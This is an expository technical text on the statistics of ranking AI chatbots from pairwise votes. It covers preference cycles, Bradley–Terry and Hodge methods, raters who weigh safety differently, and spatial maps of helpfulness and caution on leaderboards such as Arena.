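Four items can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A, each two-thirds of the time. B can beat C this often because B is always adequate, while C is usually worse but sometimes excellent. Thurstone's model, in which impressions of each item follow a bell curve, can't produce such a cycle, because the item with the higher average always wins more often. Makhijani and Ugander prove the same for any statistical model that gives each item one score and adds independent noise from the same distribution to every score.

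Random voting errors can also bring a cycle back. Suppose that from each of three models to the next, helpfulness rises by 5 and safety falls by 5. Three-fifths of voters have w = 0.4 and two-fifths have w = 0.9, and they choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities. When voters compare two neighboring models, the more helpful one gets 27% of the first group's votes and 98% of the second group's, or 55% overall. When they compare the two extremes, the more helpful one gets 12% and nearly 100%, or only 47% overall. The most helpful model therefore beats the middle one and the middle one beats the safest, but the safest beats the most helpful. This happens because the wider gap loses the more helpful model many votes in the first group but gains it few in the second, where it already had nearly all of them.

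### Counting cyclic triples

The simplest test for cycles is to check, for every set of three models, whether each model beats one of the other two and loses to the other. If a coin toss decided every contest, a quarter of these sets would be cyclic on average.

*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) applied a version of this test to AI judges that compared long answers to questions. It left out triples in which the first two choices had already ruled out a cycle, so a judge choosing at random would have violated transitivity half the time. GPT-4o violated it in 4.7% of cases, Llama 4 in 12.2% and Gemini 2.5 in 15.3%.

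In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2024) applied a standard consistency test to 244,978 comparisons from Chatbot Arena and found no statistically significant inconsistencies. They also checked whether rankings preserved the order of triples in which one model beat a second and the second beat a third. The Bradley–Terry ranking did so for 77% of triples and Elo for 68%. The remaining 23% under Bradley–Terry may not all be cyclic, because a fit can also reverse a close contest when the rest of the votes favor the model that lost it.

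Another weakness of counting triples is that it treats a 51% win like a 90% win. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026) point out in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* that the count can also misrepresent the amount of disorder, because it doesn't always fall as preferences come closer to being transitive.

One score per model can fail even without a cycle. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. Okahara and colleagues distinguish three levels of transitivity, and how often A beats C determines which of them hold here.

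| A's win rate against C | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 78% | One Bradley–Terry score per model fits exactly |
| 70% or more | Strong transitivity |
| 60% to 70% | Moderate transitivity |
| 50% to 60% | Weak transitivity: the order A, B, C still matches every majority |
| Below 50% | Cycle |

### Splitting votes into a ranking and a remainder

A method called *Hodge decomposition* takes the size of each win into account. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) introduced it for rankings. Let M_ij be the log-odds that model i beats model j. If voters have compared every pair of n models, each model's score is its average log-odds:

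s_i = (M_i1 + M_i2 + … + M_in) / n

where M_ii is zero. The *ranking part* of each result is s_i − s_j, and the *cyclic part* is whatever remains, M_ij − (s_i − s_j). Squaring each part and adding up over all pairs gives its share of the total.

Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each 60% of the time.

| Result for A against C | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A wins 69% | 100% | 0% |
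| A wins 60% | 89% | 11% |
| C wins 55% | 8% | 92% |

The second row has no cycle, but it still has a cyclic part because A's lead over C is smaller than the other two results imply. *Hodge Laplacians on graphs* (2015) calls the size of the inconsistent parts a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. The order means little if these parts are large compared with the ranking part.

When some pairs of models have never been compared, the method separates inconsistencies within triples from those around longer loops. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* gives the example of a food ranking that might hold between groups of dishes but not among similar dishes within a group. Similarly, a leaderboard might reliably separate the leading models from the small ones but not order the top ten.

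Random error also adds to the cyclic part, which can absorb far more of it than the ranking part because it has more free parameters. With 129 models, the cyclic part has 8,128 and the ranking part has 128. Okahara and colleagues therefore use a statistical model that shrinks the cyclic part toward zero unless the data support it, and that estimates the probability that each level of transitivity holds. They tested it on records of dominance among animals, not on votes about chatbots.

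### Models with several numbers per competitor

Analysts can also fit a model that allows cycles and see whether it predicts new votes better than Bradley–Terry. The *blade-chest* model, which researchers developed for games, gives each competitor a list of numbers for attack (the blade) and another for defense (the chest), plus an ordinary score γ. In one version,

log-odds that A beats B = blade_A · chest_B − blade_B · chest_A + γ_A − γ_B

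where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. With one blade number and one chest number, each competitor is a point on a plane. Three points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, with equal scores, produce a cycle in which each competitor beats the next 70% of the time.

Duan, Li and colleagues (2017), in *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity*, explain such cycles by the different views from which people can judge a competitor, with a different view deciding each contest. But the fitted numbers don't reveal what those views are. Rotating all the points around the circle leaves every predicted win rate unchanged, so neither axis can be identified as safety. (Spatial models, covered in a later section, add the raters to the map.)

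*General preference models* similarly give each individual answer several numbers instead of one. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) builds on them by separating a transitive part from a cyclic part. It proposes that general qualities such as safety and truthfulness create a hierarchy, while preferences about brevity and style create loops. Even if this hypothesis is correct, the transitive part wouldn't be a safety score, because the hierarchy would still combine safety with everything else that voters generally agree on.

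Models that allow cycles can be hard to fit. Makhijani and Ugander proved that, for a broad class of such models in which each competitor has its own numbers, the likelihood can't have the shape that guarantees a single peak. A search for the best fit may therefore stop at an inferior one. *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (Lee and Chen, 2025) avoids this problem by estimating the table of pairwise log-odds directly while limiting the table's complexity.

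Lee and Chen's results also show that these methods can detect a real departure from a single scale. In the video game StarCraft II, where players choose different strategies and units, their model correctly predicted 76.6% of held-out matches, compared with 71.3% for Bradley–Terry. In professional tennis, it did slightly worse than Bradley–Terry, at 65.2% against 65.8%. The model estimated that 70% of StarCraft triples violated transitivity, but Lee and Chen used a strict definition close to strong transitivity, so many of those triples may not be cycles.

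### How much cycles matter on Arena

Arena's votes resemble the tennis results more than the StarCraft ones. Bakshi and colleagues analyzed 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. For pairs of unrelated models, they compared the actual head-to-head result with the result implied by each model's record against shared opponents. On average the two nearly matched, with an implied gap of 1 in log-odds corresponding to an actual gap of 0.99.

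The single score underestimated how often the stronger of two related models won. Bakshi and colleagues found multipliers on the log-odds of 1.37 for versions of one model, as noted earlier, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while their records against other models implied 60.3%. The effect was in the same direction in a smaller set of votes from 2025.

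A likely reason is that related models give similar answers, so voters judge them on the few details that differ. In Thurstone's terms, a voter's impressions of the two answers rise and fall together, which leaves less random variation to obscure the better one. If impressions of unrelated models are uncorrelated, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to a correlation of 0.47 between impressions of related versions. Arena's votes can't confirm this explanation, because lasting differences between voters could have the same effect.

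This failure can't create a cycle. Bakshi and colleagues multiply the gap between two scores by a positive number, which can change how lopsided a win is but not which model wins. When they corrected for it, models moved by 2.2 points on average, and none moved by more than 8. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.9999.

They also fitted a general preference model, which allows cycles, and used *log loss*, a penalty for giving a low probability to what happened, to measure how much better it predicted votes not used in training. The flexible models they tried, including this one, reduced the penalty by at most 0.02% overall and did worse than Bradley–Terry on pairs of models missing from the training data. A few real cycles can exist even when the average gain is small. In a made-up example from Duan and colleagues, a model that missed two cycles lost only about two percentage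 points of accuracy. But cycles that were both common and strong would have given the flexible models a clear advantage, as they did in StarCraft.

Cycles therefore hardly affect the order of models on Arena's ordinary mix of prompts. The errors for related models matter more to a developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one. Bakshi and colleagues estimate that about 260 direct votes between the two versions would give the new version's win rate to within 3 percentage points. Votes from matches against other models would leave an error of about 2.5 points, however many the developer collected.

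Cycles in safety could still go unnoticed because hazardous prompts are rare. Suppose three models split votes evenly on ordinary prompts, but on the 3% of prompts that are hazardous, A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. Each model would win only 51.5% of all votes against the model it beats on hazardous prompts. Distinguishing that from an even split would take about 4,400 votes per pair, but pairs in the main analysis by Bakshi and colleagues averaged about 430 decisive votes. To rule out such a cycle, an operator would have to collect votes on hazardous prompts and test them separately.

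## Raters who weigh safety differently

A ranking can misrepresent raters even if their votes contain no cycles. Suppose a permissive AI model, A, wins 60% of its votes against a cautious one, B. Every rater may lean slightly toward A and sometimes vote the other way, or 60% of raters may always prefer A while 40% always prefer B because they put more weight on safety. The second case shows *rater heterogeneity*, which means lasting differences in what raters value. More votes average out random error but don't make these raters agree.

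### Telling disagreement from error

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that if raters must always pick a side, it's impossible to tell from anonymous votes why they are split. A 50–50 result could come from raters who all choose at random, two equal groups with fixed, opposing preferences, or raters who have no preference but had to choose.

Asking the same rater twice reveals how much of the disagreement lasts. From the formula that Saravanan and colleagues derive,

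lasting share = 1 − (how often one rater's two votes differ) / (how often two raters' votes differ)

When A wins 60% of votes, two random raters disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. If a rater who sees the same two answers again changes sides 20% of the time, lasting differences between raters account for 1 − 20/48, or 58%, of that disagreement. Raters who remember their first vote will seem more consistent than they are, which inflates this figure. To find out how many raters have no preference, the operator also has to let them abstain.

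Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data. Arena's visitors rarely judge the same two answers twice, so an operator would have to save pairs of answers and show them again.

### Pooled votes as a Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what happens when an analyst fits one score per option to votes from raters with different preferences. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a vote but is missing from the data, such as who the rater is. If raters compare all pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks the options by average win rate. This is equivalent to the *Borda count*, a voting rule in which a candidate gets one point each time a voter ranks it above another candidate.

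The best-fitting scores predict the same total number of wins for each model as it actually had. When all pairs are compared equally often, a model with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so ranking the models by score gives the same order as ranking them by total wins. This holds even if the scores predict the results of individual pairs badly.

Ranking models by average win rate gives the right order for any set of models if the Bradley–Terry model holds and raters differ only by random error. But the order can depend on which models are being compared when raters have lasting disagreements.

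### How a weaker copy changes the winner

Suppose raters split like the five voters in the previous section, three of whom preferred A. Sixty percent rank the permissive model A first, then the cautious model B, then C, a weaker copy of B. The other 40% rank B first, then C, then A.

| Model | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
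| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B ranks first, although most raters, including the median voter, prefer A to B. On Arena's scale, the Bradley–Terry fit puts B 53 points ahead of A. Without C, A would lead by 70 points, so adding C shifts the gap by 123 points in B's favor without any rater changing their mind. Every rater prefers B to C, its weaker copy, but A wins only 60% of its votes against C because the cautious raters prefer even a weak cautious model to A.

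More copies can overcome larger majorities. If a share m of raters prefers A to all the cautious models, and B has k weaker copies, then

A's average win rate = m

B's average win rate = (1 − m + k) / (k + 1)

B comes first whenever m is below (k + 1)/(k + 2). With one copy, B comes first if the majority is smaller than two-thirds. With three copies, the threshold rises to 80%, and with nine, B comes first even against a 90% majority.

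The effect doesn't favor safety in particular. If A's developer also enters a weaker copy that everyone ranks just below A, A's average rises to 73%, B's falls to 60%, and A leads again. When developers choose which models to enter, the ranking depends partly on how many models of each kind they release, even if nobody tries to exploit this. Arena's weighting compensates for comparing some pairs more often than others, but not for an imbalance between cautious and permissive models on the list.

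One copy has little effect on a leaderboard with 427 models. Even if B always beat the copy and A beat it only 60% of the time, B would gain about 0.1 percentage points of average win rate on A, or roughly one Arena point. Ten such copies would give B about seven points, the gap between the top two models in November 2026. Real votes are less predictable than in this example, so the effect should be smaller.

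The ranking also depends on how often raters see each option. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equal groups of raters and three answers. Raising the third answer's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, and collecting more data doesn't fix this. The first two answers are almost tied, with one winning 49.8% of direct votes against the other, so a small change is enough to reverse them.

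The Borda count also rewards insincere votes. If the 60% who favor A pretend to prefer C to B, B's average win rate falls to 40% and C's rises to 50%, so A comes first with 60%. To do this on Arena, voters would have to recognize the models from their answers.

### Strong preferences and weak ones

Votes show which answer a rater prefers, but not how much is at stake for them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. For the low-income minority, this information could decide whether they can afford to go. If the chatbot learns from the votes, it will mention the grants less often, a small gain for most users and a large loss for the rest. A warning about blood thinners could lose votes in the same way if most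 raters don't take them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always show which option is better on average when the size of each person's gain or loss counts. The average win rate ranks models correctly if raters' departures from the average opinion have the same distribution for every model and are independent across models. But a cautious rater likes all cautious models more than the average rater does, so that rater's departures are not independent. The paper also notes that giving stronger preferences more weight is risky because the most extreme raters could have too much influence.

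Hidden context can also be which question the raters were answering. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained scoring models on Anthropic's helpfulness votes alone, on its harmlessness votes alone, and on both sets together without labels showing which set each vote came from. They tested the models on *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Votes used for training | Scored the harmful answer above the safe one | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
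| --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Pooling votes on helpfulness and harmlessness made the model much worse at rejecting harmful answers than training on harmlessness votes alone. One remedy is to give each answer a range of scores. An answer that is helpful but harmful gets a wide range, because the two kinds of vote pull its score in opposite directions. Ranking answers by the low end of the range reduced the failure rate from 25.1% to 13.4% with one version of the method and 20.3% with another. Agreement on helpfulness fell by about two percentage points in both. The method didn't need to know which question each rater had answered, but using the low end is a cautious choice that doesn't follow from the votes.

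### How much raters disagree

*DICES Dataset* (2023) introduced a collection of safety ratings from a deliberately diverse group of people. According to *SimBench* (2025), one part contains 990 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot. The 173 raters were balanced by gender and by country, the United States or India, and each question received 72 responses on average. Raters judged whether the chatbot's last reply was unsafe for any reason, and they could answer "unsure". *A Standardized Machine-readable Dataset Documentation Format for Responsible AI* (2024) lists the five kinds of problem they considered: harm, bias, misinformation, politics and violations of a safety policy.

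By these numbers, each person rated about 410 conversations, enough to tell a consistently strict rater from one who made an odd judgment. Differences between groups are harder to measure. If 36 raters from each country judge one conversation, the margin of error on the difference is about 23 percentage points, so analysts have to average over many conversations.

DICES is also only indirect evidence about pairwise votes. A rater who calls twice as many replies unsafe may still agree with other raters about which of two replies is safer, because the rater is equally strict with both. Rankings change only if raters disagree about how to order the replies.

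HUMAINE, a leaderboard from the research recruitment company Prolific, collects pairwise votes. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) describes 174,000 votes on 33 models, with each rater's age, country, ethnicity and political affiliation. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports how far, on average, a model's rank within a group of raters was from its overall rank.

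| Raters grouped by | Average change in rank |
| --- | --- |
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better among older raters and came first in the older age groups. Older raters may prefer its style or ask different questions, so this doesn't show that they care more about safety.

Some of these changes must be due to chance. When *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* analyzed 15 of the models, the smallest ethnic group had cast 1,392 votes, or about 186 per model. With that many votes, a model's win rate has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, or 50 Arena points, which could easily move the model several places. The larger change by age is harder to explain by chance, unless the age groups were much smaller than the other groups.

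The PRISM dataset, which Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, allows a rough test of whether people who like one model also like its relatives. The weaker copy changes the ranking only if the same raters favor both it and the original. In PRISM, 1,396 people rated two to four answers at a time from 21 models. Bakshi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.50 between ratings of two versions of one model, compared with 0.14 for unrelated models, but the two versions may simply do well on the same prompts. In people's choices, Claude 2.0 and 2.1 were the only pair in which one model clearly took votes mainly from its relative. PRISM is therefore only weak evidence that copies would change a ranking.

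Arena's voters are not a representative sample of the public. Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mostly hobbyists and researchers eager to try new models. Arena now inserts blind comparisons into ordinary chats, which should add voters who only wanted an answer. But people who never visit the site still have no vote, and neither do people harmed by an answer someone else requested. If these people care more about safety than Arena's voters do, more votes from the same visitors won't correct the ranking.

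### Separate scores for different raters

The simplest remedy is to fit a separate Bradley–Terry model to each group of raters. An operator who knows voters' ages could publish one ranking per age group, or weight the votes to match the population. Splitting the votes evenly among four groups doubles each ranking's margins of error. The remedy also works only if the groups differ in how they weigh safety. If 40% of every age group favors caution, the age rankings will look alike and won't show the disagreement within each group.

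A *mixture of Bradley–Terry models* finds groups from the votes instead. It assumes a few types of rater, each with its own set of scores. With a permissive type that makes up 60% of raters and a cautious type that makes up 40%,

P(A beats B) = 0.6 × P(A beats B for the permissive type) + 0.4 × P(A beats B for the cautious type)

Shirali and colleagues prove that one set of Bradley–Terry scores generally cannot reproduce a mixture of rater types. Analysts usually fit the mixture by repeated estimation. They start with a guess at each type's scores, use those scores to estimate the probability that each rater belongs to each type, refit the scores with those probabilities as weights, and repeat the last two steps.

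Telling cautious raters from permissive ones requires several votes from each rater. Suppose 40% of raters are cautious and choose the more cautious answer 80% of the time, while the rest are permissive and choose it 20% of the time. One cautious vote raises the probability that a rater is cautious from 40% to 73%, and three in a row raise it to 98%.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, tested a related method on 1,500 simulated raters based on opinion surveys from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each rater answered 32 questions. Training a separate language model for each inferred type of rater, instead of one model on all the votes, improved predictions of raters' choices by up to 3 percentage points for Britain and Pakistan but worsened them by up to 2 points for Indonesia and Mexico. So allowing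 for types didn't reliably improve predictions, even with many votes per rater.

A *random-weight model* replaces the types with a continuous range. Each rater has their own *trade-off weight*, the w from the earlier sections, and the analyst estimates how the weights are spread across raters. This fits disagreement about safety more naturally, but the analyst needs separate measurements of each answer's helpfulness and safety. (Spatial models, in the next section, estimate positions for models and raters from the votes instead.)

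*Rater-quality models* are designed for random error. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, estimate the scores and each rater's accuracy together. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) gives the Bradley–Terry version, in which the log-odds that rater u prefers i to j are

γ_u (s_i − s_j)

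where γ_u is the rater's reliability. If the gap between two scores is 1, a rater with a reliability of 2 picks the better model 88% of the time, and one with a reliability of 0 tosses a coin.

Such a model can score raters as careless when they only hold minority values. In the example with A, B and C, if reliability cannot be negative, the best fit uses the majority's order and gives every cautious rater a reliability of zero. Their votes have no effect on the ranking, even though those votes are perfectly consistent. An operator should therefore check whether raters with low reliability contradict themselves or only disagree with the majority.

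### What two-way votes cannot determine

Chidambaram and colleagues prove that if each rater compares only one pair of answers, even votes from an infinite number of raters may not reveal how the raters' weights are distributed. Suppose half of raters reward safety exactly as strongly as the other half penalize it, and neither half cares about anything else. Their votes cancel out on every pair, so each answer wins 50% of its votes, the same result as if every rater had chosen at random.

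A choice among three answers would distinguish raters who are divided over safety from raters who choose at random. Suppose the answers have safety scores of −2, 0 and 2, and half the raters give safety a weight of 1 while the other half give it −1. Raters who choose at random pick each answer a third of the time. The divided raters pick the middle answer only 12% of the time, because half usually prefer the safest answer and half the least safe. Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier theorem to show that one three-way choice per rater is enough to determine the spread of weights, given enough raters and varied enough answers. Many varied two-way votes from each rater would also work, because the analyst could estimate each person's weights directly.

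The counterexample depends on raters who count safety against an answer. If every rater gives safety and helpfulness weights of zero or more, no two groups can cancel each other out this way. Single two-way votes would then be enough in principle, provided the analyst already knew how helpful and how safe each answer was.

Even the three-way result relies on the assumption that raters' weights are unrelated to the comparisons they see. On Arena, visitors write their own prompts, and someone who takes several medicines may both ask more medical questions and care more about safety. A statistical model could then misattribute the effects of different prompts to different values.

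Chidambaram and colleagues also simulated raters who made one choice each and belonged to three personality types, two of which were exact opposites. After learning from three-way choices, the method predicted the choices of each opposite type with 58% accuracy, compared with 52% and 55% after learning from two-way choices. Training with the true types known gave 76% and 77%, so three-way choices closed only a small part of the accuracy gap.

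*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar limit for correlations, meaning how far people who like one option also like another. It extends Thurstone's model so that a person's impressions of different options can rise and fall together. Infinitely many patterns of correlation predict the same two-way votes, so no number of these votes can reveal the correct pattern. Asking people to pick the best of three options does reveal it.

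Correlations matter most to someone choosing a set of options. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues used real sushi preferences to choose two dishes for a menu. A model with one score per dish chose fatty tuna and regular tuna. A model that learned correlations from three-way choices replaced fatty tuna with sea urchin, a divisive dish that appeals to different people than tuna does, and more people found a favorite on the menu. But the correlation model was at most about three percentage points more accurate than the one-score model at predicting which of two dishes, jokes or films a person would prefer, and it was often no better.

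### A top three for everyone

People who use a leaderboard to choose a chatbot often try several models near the top. Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, ask whether each large group of users would like at least one of those models. They describe two populations that vote on six models, a to f. In the first, 60% of users rank the models from a to f, and 40% rank them in reverse order. In the second, users have ten different rankings, and everyone's favorite is a, b or c.

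Both populations produce the same win rate for every pair, so no analysis of the pooled votes can tell them apart, and the Bradley–Terry ranking is a, b, c, d, e, f for both. In the second population, the top three include every user's favorite, but in the first they are the three models that 40% of users like least. If those users want caution and a, b and c are all permissive, following the leaderboard will lead them to three models they dislike.

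Haghtalab and colleagues propose a standard called *local stability*. A list of the top k models meets it if, for every model left off the list, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the list. The top three in the first population fail because 40% of users prefer f to all of them, which is above the one-third limit.

To see whether this could happen on Arena, they simulated users who ranked 20 leading models, basing the rankings on Arena's results for 20 categories of prompt. The Bradley–Terry ranking failed the standard for lists of the top four or five models when users within a category had similar preferences. It passed for every list length when preferences were very diverse, because no group was large enough to object. The simulated groups came from differences between prompts, not between people, so the result doesn't show that Arena currently neglects people who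 care more about safety.

Their alternative builds the list in stages, each time looking for models that suit the users dissatisfied with the earlier choices. It met the standard for every list length in the simulation, but its mathematical guarantee is much weaker. For a full ranking, the guarantee allows at least 64 times as many dissatisfied users as the standard does, so it guarantees nothing about the top 64 models.

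The method also needs more than one vote from each user. The number of comparisons per user grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list, and the site has to choose each pair based on the user's earlier votes, so Haghtalab and colleagues could not run the method on Arena's existing votes. Even with the right data, local stability protects large groups of users whatever they want. A group that prefers a model with few safeguards therefore has the same claim to a place near the top for its preferred model as a group that wants a safer one.

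## Mapping models and raters in more than one dimension

An analyst can estimate how raters' trade-off weights vary only if someone has already measured how helpful and how safe each answer is. Spatial methods try to do without those measurements by using raters' choices to estimate a position for each AI model, and often for each rater. If safety affects the choices, one direction on the resulting map might correspond to safety, even though nobody asked raters about it.

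### Maps from similarities

*Multidimensional scaling* turns judgments of how different things are into a map. Suppose people rate the difference between chatbots A and B as 3, between B and C as 4, and between A and C as 7. The three fit on a straight line with B in the middle. If people instead rate the difference between A and C as 5, the three form a right triangle, so the map needs a second dimension. An exact map of many chatbots may need many dimensions, but analysts usually keep the two or three that reproduce the distances best.

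Such a map shows which models are alike but not which are better. Its layout also depends on the kind of similarity measured. Bakshi and colleagues compared the wording of AI models and found that versions of the same model were 2.4 to 3.0 standard deviations more alike than the average pair. A map of those similarities would probably group models by family, even if members of a family differed in safety.

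### Ideal points and directions

A map of preferences needs raters as well as models. In 1950 the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed *unfolding*, in which each rater has an *ideal point* and prefers whichever option is nearer to it. If the options lie along a line, folding the line at a rater's ideal point puts the options in that rater's order of preference. The analyst has only the preferences and works backward from them to unfold the line.

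In the *vector model*, each rater is a direction and prefers the option further along it. Desarbo, Oliver and de Soete, in *A Probabilistic Multidimensional Scaling Vector Model*, fit this kind of map to paired comparisons. Let x_i be the position of model i, y_r the ideal point of rater r, and w_r the direction of rater r. Then rater r prefers i to j if

|x_i − y_r| < |x_j − y_r| (ideal point)

w_r · x_i > w_r · x_j (vector)

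With two dimensions, w_r · x_i is the weighted sum of helpfulness and safety from the earlier sections. In the example below, the second dimension is *caution*, which runs from recklessness to over-refusal.

| Model | Helpfulness | Caution | Rater 1: 0.8 × helpfulness + 0.2 × caution | Rater 2: 0.2 × helpfulness + 0.8 × caution | Rater 1: squared distance from (4, 2) | Rater 2: squared distance from (4, 3) |
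| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 1 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 13 | 8 |

Rater 1 ranks the models A, B, C under both rules. Rater 2 ranks them C, B, A by direction but B, A, C by distance. B lies halfway between A and C, so its weighted sum is always the average of theirs. Ranking by direction therefore can't put B first, but ranking by distance can if the rater's ideal point is closer to B than to A or C.

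More helpfulness is usually better, so a direction suits it. Caution is different, because a user may dislike both a chatbot that hands out drug doses carelessly and one that won't discuss ibuprofen at all. An analyst can combine the two rules by giving each rater an ideal level of caution, c_r:

value of model i to rater r = a·h_i − b(c_i − c_r)²

This is still an ideal-point model, but with the ideal level of helpfulness, H, extremely far away. Expanding −(h_i − H)² gives −H² + 2H·h_i − h_i². The first term is the same for every AI model, and if H is large enough, the second is so much larger than the third that each extra unit of helpfulness adds a nearly constant amount to the score. Carroll and De Soete explain in *Toward a New Paradigm for the Study of Multiattribute Choice Behavior* that the vector model is in general this limiting case of unfolding.

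The level of caution a rater prefers may be too low to prevent harm. A model can also be cautious without making anyone safer, for example by refusing to explain how to kill a frozen computer process. Even a well-fitted map may therefore have an axis for caution but none for safety.

### Raters who waver

Real raters are inconsistent, so a usable map has to predict probabilities. De Soete and Carroll developed a maximum-likelihood method for the *wandering vector model*, in which a rater's weights vary at random around an average from one comparison to the next. De Soete, Carroll and DeSarbo, in *The wandering ideal point model*, did the same for ideal points. If the variation is normal, independent and has a variance of 1 in each dimension, then

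P(i beats j) = Φ( (u_i − u_j) / |x_i − x_j| )

Let μ be the rater's average direction or average ideal point. Then u_i is μ · x_i in the vector version and μ · x_i − ½|x_i|² in the ideal-point version. If rater 2's ideal point varies around (4, 3), B beats A 75% of the time, B beats C 94% of the time, and A beats C 67% of the time.

Dividing by the distance between the two options makes similar options easier to tell apart. In Carroll and De Soete's example, someone torn between vacations in Hawaii and Acapulco would always take Hawaii plus a dollar over Hawaii alone, but the dollar would hardly affect their choice between Hawaii and Acapulco. One score per option can't produce both results. Arena votes show a milder version of this pattern, since contests between related AI models are more lopsided than their scores imply. Both wandering models guarantee moderate transitivity, so one rater's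 win rates can't form a cycle, unlike in the models built to allow cycles.

Distance affects how lopsided the votes are, so an analyst can estimate distance from lopsidedness, even with pooled votes. Carroll and De Soete did this with data from 234 undergraduates, who had said which of two celebrities they would rather interview for 15 minutes. The celebrities were three politicians, three film stars and three athletes. A two-dimensional ideal-point map fitted the pooled choices better than the vector version or a single Thurstone scale.

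One axis separated the politicians from the film stars and athletes. The other separated the film stars from the athletes, but all the film stars were women and everyone else was a man, so it is impossible to tell from the votes whether that axis reflected profession or gender. The same problem would arise with chatbots if the most cautious ones were also the most formal.

The wandering models can recover two dimensions from pooled votes because they treat all inconsistency as the result of shifting weights or ideals. The earlier weighted sum had the same amount of random error for every pair, so overall votes couldn't separate helpfulness from safety. If raters are inconsistent for other reasons, such as misreading an answer, the wandering models' estimated distances will be wrong.

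### Fitting a map step by step

The analyst starts with a table that has a row for each rater and a column for each pair of models. Each cell records which model the rater chose or is left blank. With 129 models there are 8,256 columns, and nearly every cell is blank. A computer then searches for the positions of raters and models that make the recorded votes most probable. It can keep the models' positions fixed while it fits the raters', then do the reverse, and repeat until the positions stop changing.

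To choose the number of dimensions, the analyst hides some of the votes, fits maps with one, two and three dimensions to the rest, and checks which map best predicts the hidden votes. The fit to the votes used for fitting can't settle the choice, because adding dimensions never makes the best fit worse. The analyst must also leave some of each rater's votes unhidden, because otherwise there is no way to estimate that rater's position.

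As with the blade-chest model, the votes don't determine the axes. If the analyst rotates the models and raters in the example above together by 45 degrees, the new axes are (helpfulness + caution)/√2 and (caution − helpfulness)/√2, which would naturally be called "overall quality" and "strictness". The rotated map predicts every vote exactly as well as the original.

Naming an axis therefore takes outside information. Suppose the analyst knows how often each model gives a harmless answer to a fixed set of hazardous prompts. Regressing that rate on the map coordinates gives

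safety_i = a + b_1·x_i1 + b_2·x_i2 + error

Measured safety rises fastest in the direction (b_1, b_2). If the regression fits well, the analyst can rotate the map so that one axis points that way and estimate how much weight each rater puts on that axis. A poor fit means the map contains little information about safety, perhaps because raters could not recognize the dangerous answers. The analyst should test the direction on models left out of the regression, because some direction will always fit the data partly by chance. With ten models and two coordinates, coordinates unrelated to safety still explain 22% of its variance on average.

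### Too few votes from each person

Most voters on a public site cast too few votes for an analyst to place them on a two-dimensional map. One error-free vote shows only which half of the circle a rater's direction lies in. If the differences between models point in random directions, k error-free votes narrow that direction to an average range of 360/(k + 1) degrees, which is 72 degrees after four votes and 21 after 16. Raters who value both safety and helpfulness already lie within the same 90 degrees, so four error-free votes reveal little about which of them put more weight on safety, and real votes, which contain errors, reveal even less.

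A safety dimension is harder to detect when hazardous prompts are rare. Suppose being safer raises a model's chance of winning from 50% to 73% on the 3% of prompts that are hazardous, and has no effect on the rest. Its overall win rate rises to 50.7%. If an analyst doesn't know which prompts are hazardous, accounting for this effect reduces the log loss of the predictions by only about 0.01%. A test on held-out votes could easily reject the dimension as noise. A smaller panel of raters who each judge dozens of pairs, many of them on hazardous prompts, would be more useful for mapping safety than a much larger public log.

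### A map from Arena votes

Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, fitted a spatial model to 1.37 million Arena votes on 129 AI models, pooled across voters. Leaving aside their treatment of ties,

log-odds that i beats j = (m_i − m_j) / √( d_i + d_j + |λ_i − λ_j|² )

where m_i is the model's score, d_i is its own variability and λ_i is its position in three dimensions. As in the wandering models, votes between two AI models are more lopsided when their positions are close. But here the score is a separate number that doesn't depend on the position.

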